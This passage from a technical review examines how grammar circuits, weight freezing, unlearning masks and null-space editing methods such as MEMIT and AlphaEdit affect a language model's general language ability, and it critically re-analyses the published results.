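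| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Overlap, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At 5%, the figures are close to Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since one study counts neurons and the other counts connections. But the trend makes sense, because the few neurons that matter most for a task are fairly specialized, while a larger set includes neurons that many tasks share. Hanna and colleagues had to use larger sets because they required each circuit to be sufficient for its task. Han and colleagues selected the most important neurons without testing whether they were sufficient.

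The later study's choice of tasks also favours a higher overlap. Three of its eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "this hat" and "these hats", and two more test other kinds of agreement. The determiner–noun tasks form three of the 28 possible pairs. If those three pairs had an overlap of 50%, the other 25 would need to average only about 5% to give the reported average of 9.9%. The three pairs probably do have a high overlap, given Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results.

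Model size is a less convincing explanation. Same-domain overlap was 3.5 times cross-domain overlap in both the model with 24 billion weights and the one with 70 billion, and the highest ratio, 5.9, came from a model with 32 billion. These are all chat models and are larger than the base models Hanna and colleagues studied, so size could still matter below 24 billion weights. But the same pipeline found a language group even in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. When the researchers left out the language tasks, most of the remaining structure in GPT-2 disappeared.

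### Grammar and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) controlled the tasks more tightly and compared only grammar and arithmetic circuits, in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. They used the same method as Hanna and colleagues, but in their main analysis they kept the top 2.5% of connections for every task.

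Researchers showed that a circuit depends on what the model has to do, not just on the words in the prompt. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" gave similar circuits, but calculating an expression and spelling it out in words gave different ones. They then compared finding the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5" with finding the head word of the innermost phrase in "many students study". Both tasks involve working out which parts belong together, but neither circuit could do much of the other's task.

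Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic are largely separate. In their results for Qwen3-8B, however, some language circuits also perform poorly on other language tasks. Each number is the share of performance that the circuit recovers, and it can be slightly below zero or above one.

| Circuit | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Word categories | Sentence parsing | Arithmetic |
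|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Word categories | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.29 |
| Sentence parsing | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for language, as we would expect if language and arithmetic were cleanly separated. But the agreement circuit recovers 24% of performance on arithmetic and only 3% on sentence parsing, which is also a language task. On average, the four language circuits do better on arithmetic than on each other's tasks. They also recover between 14% and 47% of arithmetic performance in three of the other four models (all but Gemma 2 2B).

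The fixed size of the circuits may explain some of this transfer. Hanna and colleagues needed only 0.71% of connections for agreement, so a circuit with 2.5% probably includes many that agreement doesn't need. But the arithmetic and parsing circuits are too small to recover 85% of performance on their own tasks. When Kisako and colleagues instead gave each task in Qwen3-8B the smallest circuit that passed 85%, language and arithmetic separated more clearly.

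The parsing task is also an odd test of grammar. The model has to name the head word of a phrase, which requires knowledge of linguistic terms and copying a word from the prompt. The task's circuit recovered 47% of performance on spelling out arithmetic expressions, which also requires reproducing what the prompt contains. Without the parsing task, the language circuits look more alike, but the transfer between them is still uneven. The pronoun circuit recovers 53% of performance on word categories, while the word-category circuit recovers 8% on pronouns. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap need not mean independence, because a few shared connections may support several tasks.

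### Inducing aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia tend to speak in fragments with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia can speak fluently but make little sense. If grammar and meaning depended on separate parts of a model, disabling either part should produce the matching failure. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce these failures by disabling attention heads.

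The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They added a separate category for machine noise, such as endless repetition and stray brackets, because earlier attempts to give models aphasia had often produced only such noise. The category helps distinguish impaired language from a general breakdown, which a perplexity in the millions cannot do.

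Their search disabled each head by itself and ranked the heads by how strongly the output resembled the target type. It then disabled heads together, in that order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, and restored every head that wasn't needed. Across seven models, two tasks (the story and the sandwich instructions) and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's and any aphasia), it succeeded in 38 of 42 cases. Removing weights with guidance from the same classifier succeeded in 25. An older method that does not use the classifier succeeded in only two. It removes the 1% of weights with the highest product of weight and gradient, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Human experts agreed with the classifier about 90% of the damaged models' answers.

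This is weaker evidence for localization than the success rate suggests. The search adjusts the set of heads until the answer to one prompt gets the right label, so it shows that a model can fail in this way but not that grammar depends mainly on those heads. It also disables heads by setting their output to zero. The sets for different types of aphasia overlapped a lot, which counts against a neat division between grammar and meaning.

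Researchers also disagree about whether damaged models resemble patients at all. The paper cites one group that reproduced individual patients' errors in naming pictures, and another that found that the errors of damaged language models were unlike those of people with aphasia. People editing a model don't need to settle this question, since broken grammar is worth preventing whether or not it resembles a human disorder.

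The researchers also induced aphasia without disabling any part of the model. They averaged the model's activity over transcripts from people with one type of aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. The effect carried over to other tasks better than that of disabling heads, which suggests that a direction can capture something broader than a set of heads. The directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were similar, so they don't separate grammar from meaning either.

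### What a protected set would have to contain

The results are a reason to combine circuits for many constructions rather than rely on one. An editor could keep adding circuits until the set covers most of the circuit for a construction left out of it. That construction should be unlike the others, because covering a second kind of determiner–noun agreement proves little. The set should also include the shared connections between feed-forward layers and any heads whose loss harms many abilities. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" and suggest that they perform computations needed for language in general. The heads might instead be more examples of parts that stop the whole model working when set to zero, but that would also be a reason to protect them.

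Even a large collection of grammar circuits would leave out whatever the paired inputs have in common, such as the expectation of a verb after "The keys on the cabinet". Contrasts between more dissimilar inputs would capture some of it. The editor could also require the model's activity on a sample of ordinary text to stay the same, which doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right contrast. The sample would also help protect the connections that the 85% rule discards.

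Connections are still hard to protect during editing because they have no weights of their own. A connection is one component's contribution to the sum that another component takes as input. To preserve a connection from a feed-forward layer to a later head, the editor has to keep the head's weights and the part of the layer's output that the head responds to. Freezing the whole layer would preserve that output, as long as the layer's input also stayed the same. But every circuit uses every feed-forward layer, so freezing them all would leave methods such as ROME with no weights to edit.

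The low overlap between formal and functional circuits may allow a finer solution. At the median overlap of 0.11, a functional circuit shares about a fifth of its connections with a formal circuit of the same size. Protecting one grammar circuit would therefore leave most of the functional circuit free to change, though protecting dozens would leave less. To change the rest, an editor would have to alter each feed-forward layer while keeping its output steady in the directions that the grammar circuits use. None of these circuit studies tried such an edit.

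## Freezing or masking weights during training and unlearning

Some researchers have located parts of a model and then trained it with some weights held fixed. The procedure has four steps.

1. Score every weight on text that represents the abilities to keep, for example by multiplying the weight by its gradient.
2. Choose a cut-off, such as the top 5% of scores.
3. Block all changes to the weights above it.
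4. Train the rest as usual.

In the simplest kind of training, each update then becomes

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of weight j and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The mask mⱼ is 0 for a protected weight and 1 for any other. In practice it is safer to mask the finished update than the gradient. Many training algorithms also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight with a blocked gradient can still drift.

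Even then, a frozen weight can end up doing its old job on unfamiliar input, because earlier weights are still changing.

### Freezing the core region during Arabic training

Zhang and colleagues tested freezing on Llama 2 7B, using the core linguistic region they had located. They trained the model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once with every weight free to change and once with the top-scoring 5% frozen, and ran both versions at two learning rates. At the lower rate, freezing made very little difference. At a rate ten times higher, the perplexities were:

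| Language | Before training | All weights trained | Top 5% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| English | 7.7 or 14.0 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Chinese | 8.7 or 6.5 | 563.4 | 90.8 |

The starting values are uncertain because the paper doesn't specify the test text for this experiment. The first figure in each cell comes from the paper's test of 30 languages, and the second from the retraining experiment described earlier, which used English web text, Chinese WeChat posts, and a model missing only its least important weights.

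Both versions learned Arabic equally well, so freezing did not protect Chinese merely by blocking the edit. Even with freezing, Chinese perplexity was 91, at least ten times its starting value. Measured by the loss, freezing prevented a little over 40% of the harm to Chinese. For English, it prevented 9% or 23%, depending on the starting value.

Chinese may have improved more than English because it was one of the six languages that Zhang and colleagues used to score the weights, and English was not. English also had less room to improve, since Llama 2 was trained mainly on English and forgot less of it. Testing several languages not used in the scoring would help separate these explanations.

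Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run with a random 5% of weights frozen, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of weights mattered. A random set might well do worse, because the top-scoring weights include those of the fragile outlier dimensions. But in that case, freezing the outlier dimensions alone might have worked as well as freezing the whole region, and would give an editor a much smaller and more useful set of weights to protect.

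Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate moves the core region too far and so disturbs what the languages share. They concede that freezing is unsuitable for very large training sets, and plan to limit how far the core weights can move rather than freeze them completely. They add that freezing can be combined with replay, which mixes old text into the new training data.

### Forgetting and the amount learned

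Freezing can also reduce forgetting by limiting how much the model learns. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied this with simple facts, such as which country a place is in. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 of each and measured its accuracy on other facts it had known before training.

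Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the answer format, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than training itself.

The researchers repeated the training with different parts of the model frozen:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
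|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward, input tables only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward, output table only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Attention, value table only | 0.5% | 90.1% |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much new factual content the model takes in, whichever weights are frozen. The overall pattern supports this but is less regular than they claim. Training only the value table, one of attention's four weight tables, taught the model almost no new facts, yet it harmed held-out facts more than training the feed-forward output table did. That run also scored only 92% on the known facts in its own training data, so the model may have learned the answer format less well.

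The paper is also inconsistent about attention. In the table above, training all of attention preserves the held-out facts, but in a discussion of larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that only one attention table may change.

Training only attention thus appears to protect general language ability well because it blocks the edit. This objection applies only partly to the Arabic experiment, since both versions reached the same Arabic perplexity. However, perplexity is too coarse to show whether they learned equally many new facts.

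Forgetting also depends on the names in the new facts, not only on how many facts the model learns. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million invented facts, each giving the country of an imaginary place. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by only about 4.

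They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the untrained model's activity was for each kind of name and for real cities, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in the same direction. After 10,000 new facts of each kind, forgetting followed the similarity:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts (points) |
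|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with ROME's picture of memory, in which each new fact also shifts the output for overlapping keys. One new fact rarely changes an old answer, but the shifts accumulate. In their model, the risk to an old fact rises with the sum of the squared overlaps between its key and all the new keys, and falls as the old answer's margin over its nearest competitor grows.

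If this is right, freezing selected weights is an imprecise form of protection. Two places with overlapping keys use many of the same weights, so the weights can't be separated into one set for the new fact and another for the old fact.

If the account is right, weakly held knowledge should also suffer most, and some of the results fit this. Accuracy fell by 21 points on facts that the model had answered correctly only under some prompts, and by 13 points on facts it knew well. By analogy, rare words and constructions might be more vulnerable than common ones, but these experiments tested only factual recall.

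### LoKI: training only the least important weights

An editor can instead find the weights that matter least and train only those. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) does this within the output table of each feed-forward layer. (This is not the group that trained the grammaticality classifier.) Each row computes one coordinate of the layer's output, so Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows per layer. LoKI selects the rows to train as follows.

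1. Run the model on questions from MMLU and score every row by a version of integrated gradients with seven steps.
2. For each question, pick the lowest-scoring rows in every layer, up to a fixed quota. With a quota of 10%, that is 409 rows per layer.
3. Count how often each row was picked, and keep the most frequent ones until each layer has filled its quota.
4. Freeze everything else and train.

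Even with a quota of 30%, the trainable rows contain only 563 million weights, or about 7% of the model. The other 93% is protected, whereas Zhang and colleagues protected only 5%. The selection doesn't depend on the new task, so it has to be made only once per model.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to call software functions and compared LoKI with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. DoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA. The last column shows the average percentage lost across six tests of world knowledge, mathematics, common sense, programming and following instructions.

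| Method | Function-calling accuracy | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 20% of rows | 58.2% | 1.2% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 58.9% | 0.9% |

(The paper gives 0.93% for the 20% quota and 1.23% for the 30% quota, but its scores on the individual tests yield the reverse, so the two were probably swapped.)

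The fairest comparison is between DoRA and LoKI at 30%, because they learned the task equally well. LoKI lost about a fifth as much general ability as DoRA.

In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model, to rank search results. Training all the weights reduced its general ability by 84% on the same measure, while LoKI at 30% reduced it by only 0.5% and did slightly better on the ranking task. The 0.5% is an average that includes large changes in both directions. The score on TriviaQA, a test of world knowledge, fell from 24.4 to 20.1, an 18% drop. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 31.0 to 38.4, which offset most of the losses on other tests.

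Oddly, the small model lost less when more rows were trainable. It lost 8.9% with a quota of 10% but only 0.5% with a quota of 30%. Wang and colleagues believe this is because they used lower learning rates for larger quotas; the rate at 30% was 0.4 times the rate at 10%. If so, some of LoKI's advantage may come from low learning rates rather than the choice of rows.

Zeroing the 1% of rows that LoKI scores as most important reduced Llama 3.1 8B's general ability by 36.7%, while zeroing the 1% scored as least important reduced it by 11.4%. The scores therefore help identify the rows that matter more, but general ability also depends on the rows that LoKI treats as spare.

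The other test removed the equal quotas and chose rows from the whole of Qwen2.5 0.5B, with the same total number:

| Rows trained | General ability lost |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring, equal quota in each layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole model | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring in the whole model | 39.0% |

Spreading the changes across all layers reduced the loss by almost 22 points, while choosing low-scoring rows instead of high-scoring ones reduced it by less than 9. Wang and colleagues do not report a run with random rows and equal quotas, which would show whether the scores help once the changes are spread out.

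LoKI also protects what MMLU measures, which is mostly knowledge. Its effect on formal competence is unknown because none of the six tests of general ability measures grammar directly or covers a language other than English.

### Weighing forget data against retain data

In unlearning, the weights that hold the unwanted material may also serve material that the model should keep. Researchers therefore score each part of the model on both the forget data and the retain data. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used the two scores to decide which neurons to delete, a method they call selective pruning. For each neuron they calculated

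score = A_forget / (A_retain + ε)

where A is the neuron's average absolute activation on the data and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 2 on computer code and 0.5 on ordinary text scores about 4. One that averages 10 on code and 8 on text scores only 1.25 and is likely to survive, although it is much more active on code. The ratio thus protects shared neurons without a separate protected set. But it also favours neurons that are hardly active at all. One that averages 0.02 on code and 0.001 on text scores nearly 20 if ε is very small.

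Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated the process, because other neurons sometimes take over the function of deleted ones. They tried to remove several models' ability to predict computer code while keeping their ability to predict ordinary text from the Pile, a large general collection. In OPT-6.7B, Meta's model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy on code by 35% also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 5%. An 80% reduction on code came with a 20% reduction on ordinary text. When perplexity on code rose to 64 times its original value, perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which is serious damage to language ability.

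Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from ordinary text, as one would expect if similar tasks share more neurons. The result also depended on the model and on which neurons were deleted. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons deleted | Attention neurons deleted |
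|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Unlike Pythia, OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more specialized. The three models differ in other ways, including their training data, so this remains a guess.

The method did better on a narrower target, reducing toxic comments. The researchers deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama 2 7B. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, while perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94 and MMLU accuracy fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. However, the model had produced few toxic comments to begin with, and the researchers did not test how quickly retraining would restore the removed abilities.

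### When most of the neurons are shared

*SIMU* (2025) changes the neurons that matter for the forget data by training them instead of deleting them. In one setting on OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, 1,768 neurons were critical to the forget data alone and 14,968 to both the forget data and the retain data. So 89% of the neurons an editor might want to change were also ones to protect. Leaving the shared neurons out of the training brought no clear benefit.

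A count like this depends heavily on the cut-off for calling a neuron "critical". In Han and colleagues' experiments, the sets of neurons for unrelated tasks overlapped more as the researchers enlarged them, so a stricter cut-off might leave fewer shared neurons here as well. A shared neuron also doesn't prove that the two kinds of data are inseparable, because it might respond to both but affect the model's output on each through different weights. Showing that they are inseparable takes a controlled test of entanglement.

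*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) exploits that possibility by deciding weight by weight. Let u be a weight's gradient for the unlearning loss, which training tries to reduce, and r its gradient for the loss on the retain data. An unlearning update moves the weight by −ηu and so changes the retain loss by about −ηur. If u and r have the same sign, the retain loss falls or at least does not rise. If their signs differ, it rises. MUDMAN's mask therefore allows an update only where the signs agree:

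m = 1 if ur > 0, and 0 otherwise

The protected set now consists of the weights that would do harm if they moved in the direction unlearning requires. Unlike a fixed list of important weights, this set can change during training, and an important weight may still be updated if it moves in a harmless direction.

MUDMAN found individual weights to be a better grain for this mask than whole neurons. A small example suggests why. Suppose a neuron has two weights:

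| | u | r | ur | Decision for the single weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | allow |
| Weight 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | block |

The products add up to −0.05, so a mask for whole neurons would block changes to both weights, including the useful one. If r for weight 2 were 0.1 instead, the sum would be 0.01, and the mask would allow both changes, including the harmful one.

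The guarantee holds only for small updates and only for the retain data. A rare construction that never appears in that data contributes nothing to r, so the mask does not protect it.

The same overlap complicates edits meant to change a model's manner rather than its knowledge. *DPN-LE* (2026) deals with neurons that serve both personality and general ability.

### Choosing the grain, the cut-off and the strength

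Masking individual weights restricts an edit the least, but the mask is large. For Llama 2 7B, it needs nearly seven billion entries, or more than 800 megabytes at one bit each. LoKI needs only a list of rows, and it can store the trainable rows as a separate table. For a fixed set, coarse units may be enough if the edit and general ability share few of them. If they share most of them, as in the SIMU experiment, masking whole neurons either blocks much of the edit or protects very little.

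None of these studies offers a principled rule for the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues report only one size, 5%, for the frozen region. Wang and colleagues varied the quota, but in the smaller model they also varied the learning rate. It would be better to try several sizes with everything else fixed, and plot the success of the edit against the damage to general language ability for each.

The cut-off matters less if the protection is soft. A soft penalty lets every weight change but adds a cost to the training loss:

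total loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is the weight's original value, Fⱼ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Fⱼ is the same for every weight, this is a plain penalty on distance from the original weights. If Fⱼ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, the method is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). FisherEdit applies a similar idea to factual edits. A hard freeze is the extreme case, in which the penalty is infinite for protected weights and zero for the rest.

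Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods on their factual task, each at its best setting:

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Plain penalty on distance | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

EWC was at a disadvantage here because the researchers had no access to the model's original training data and instead estimated importance from a sample of the known facts. Even so, the gap between self-distillation and the other methods is large.

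Self-distillation constrains the model's predictions rather than particular weights. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts. While training on new facts, they penalized the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and those of the changing model. The weights could change considerably as long as the next-token probabilities stayed similar.

In the experiment with realistic place names, matching only the copy's 76 most probable tokens, rather than the whole distribution, was enough to reduce forgetting to about 3 points. Matching 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as with no protection. The weight-freezing studies lack this kind of matched control.

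The success of self-distillation weakens the case for locating language ability in order to protect it, because the method works without knowing where an ability sits. In these tests it also allowed the model to learn new facts, which freezing the feed-forward layers did not. Freezing is still an option when the aim is to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model to follow general instructions, updating only attention left it with 86.0% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 79.5% after ordinary training, but its answers won 47.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 50.5%. Self-distillation scored 85.2% on the facts and won 52.3% of the comparisons. The tests used only 229 factual questions and 200 instructions, so the differences between attention-only training and self-distillation may be partly noise.

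The first sign that protection is too strong or too broad is that the edit becomes less effective. When Kaplan and colleagues increased the strength of EWC, accuracy on held-out facts rose to 86.9%, but the share of new facts learned dropped to 44.4%. A less obvious sign is that the unprotected weights have to change more than usual to achieve the same edit, which can cause damage elsewhere.

If the set of protected weights is too small, the edit works but performance on held-out text deteriorates nearly as much as it would without protection, as it did for English in the Arabic experiment. This can also happen because the set contains the wrong weights. Enlarging the set in steps and comparing it with random sets of the same sizes helps to distinguish the two causes. If the damage falls faster with the chosen weights than with random ones, the chosen weights were worth protecting but there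 were too few of them. If it falls at the same rate, choosing weights by their scores worked no better than choosing them at random.

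## Keeping factual edits out of protected directions

Freezing a weight blocks changes for every input, including inputs where a change would do no harm. Factual edits allow a more selective constraint because methods such as ROME and MEMIT add a known matrix Δ to a specific weight matrix. An editor can therefore calculate in advance how the edit will change that matrix's output for a given input.

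The edit adds a change Δ to W, the second weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, which turns a key k into a value Wk. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 coordinates and a value has 4,096. The edit shifts the output for any key k′ by Δk′. If Δk′ is zero at every position in a text, the edited model makes the same predictions on that text as before, even if every weight in W has changed.

### MEMIT's compromise

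Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit to the keys and values the layer had to store. MEMIT then adds the new facts to the same fit. Let the columns of K₀ be the stored keys and those of V₀ their values, and let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts. MEMIT looks for the Δ that minimizes

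‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts. Since WK₀ = V₀, the second is just ‖ΔK₀‖², the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero, and writing R for V₁ − WK₁, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME balances the same two aims. However, ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error, which lets it edit thousands of facts at once.

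The keys stored during training are unknown, so MEMIT estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from a sample. It averages kkᵀ over ordinary inputs to the layer and multiplies the result by a constant λ, which sets how much weight the old keys get. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives typical settings of 100,000 samples from Wikitext, with λ at 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

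The stored keys therefore represent general text and knowledge. They reflect what the layer computes as the model processes Wikipedia text, which mixes names, dates and verb endings, and no step of the method separates grammar from the rest. Meng and colleagues list linguistic knowledge among the things their subject–relation–object triples do not cover.

MEMIT writes a batch of facts in three steps.

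1. For each fact, find a hidden state at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer, even after various random opening words.
2. In the first layer to be edited, use the formula to supply an equal share of the required change. GPT-J has six such layers, so the share is one sixth.
3. Run the model again, because the first edit has altered what later layers receive. The next layer supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest.

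This works well in a single pass. After Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the model preferred the new answer to the true one in 98.9% of cases. Its fluency score, which reflects how varied its wording is, fell only from 622 to 620.

Writing the same facts in several rounds is harder than writing them in a single pass, where the formula takes account of all the keys together. Each new edit can disturb the previous ones, and small disturbances to everything else add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, up to 2,000 facts, and found that answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse. On Llama 3 8B, as described earlier, 20 rounds of 100 edits destroyed the model's general ability.

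### AlphaEdit's projection

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drops the second term of MEMIT's objective and rules out the disturbance entirely. It first finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the stored keys lies along it. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. If they form the columns of a matrix Û, then P = ÛÛᵀ is a projection that keeps only the part of a key in those unused directions.

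AlphaEdit then solves for the best edit of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0, the edit has no effect on any stored key, whatever its size. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits avoid disturbing them, and the identity matrix I keeps the edit from growing too large.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose that all the stored keys lie along (1, 0), that the new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), and that r is the intended change to its value. The simplified ROME formula gives Δ = r(0.6, 0.8), and the projected edit, without the stabilizing I, is Δ = r(0, 1.25). Both change the output for the new key by exactly r, but they affect other keys differently:

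| Key | Shift from plain edit | Shift from projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the new fact | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), stored | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.995, 0.1), not in the sample | 0.677 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | 0.8 | 1.25 |

(All shifts are multiples of r.) The projection protects the stored keys perfectly and reduces the shift for a key that closely resembles them to an eighth of the intended change. But an unsampled key in the free direction shifts more than under the plain edit, because the edit must make the whole change through that direction. This shift grows as the new fact's key gets closer to the stored ones. For a new fact with the key (0.995, 0.1), the projected edit would be r(0, 10), eight times as large as in the example. The stabilizing term prevents such large edits, but only by giving the new fact less than the intended change.

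MEMIT's formula gives the same answer, r(0, 1.25), in this example. If there is an unused direction, MEMIT's edit brings both terms of its objective to zero. The two methods differ only when the stored keys leave no direction completely free.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, a collection of false facts such as a new sport for a well-known athlete. These are their results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

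| | New answer preferred (%) | Neighbouring facts kept (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 89.5 | 635 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 622 |

The first two scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%. MEMIT's model scored close to that. AlphaEdit's model still wrote varied text, and its GLUE and MMLU scores held up after 3,000 edits. But it lost over 20 points on neighbouring facts, which concern subjects similar to the edited ones. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the neighbours' keys probably have large components in the directions that the edits used.

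Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced the edit success and neighbour scores but could not confirm that the edited models write well. The code for generating text seemed to mishandle prompts of different lengths. Replacing that code brought results for the unedited models closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or some other fault in the code was to blame. If it was the editing, AlphaEdit damages language in a way that comparisons between two answers don't detect.

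They also tried AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B and two small Llama 3.2 models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Phi-3 was close to chance on CounterFact even before editing, so that result is weak evidence against the method. They suspect that Gemma fails because it rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This could explain why the edits missed their targets, since the formula assumes that changes to the output add up. But it doesn't explain why Gemma's score on unrelated questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, because an output that hasn't changed will still be the same after rescaling. The edits must therefore have changed the outputs for keys they were supposed to leave alone.

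### When the stored keys fill the space

A Llama 3 8B key has 14,336 coordinates, so 100,000 stored keys will span all 14,336 dimensions unless they follow some exact pattern. In the two-dimensional example, the stored keys span both dimensions as soon as one of them points even slightly away from (1, 0). The null space then contains only zero, so P is zero and AlphaEdit cannot make any edit.

AlphaEdit avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues put the cut-off at 0.01. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, confirm that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank and conclude that the promised protection exists only in theory. They measure leakage by

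‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

which is the total shift in the outputs for the stored keys. It should be zero for AlphaEdit. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it instead grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's.

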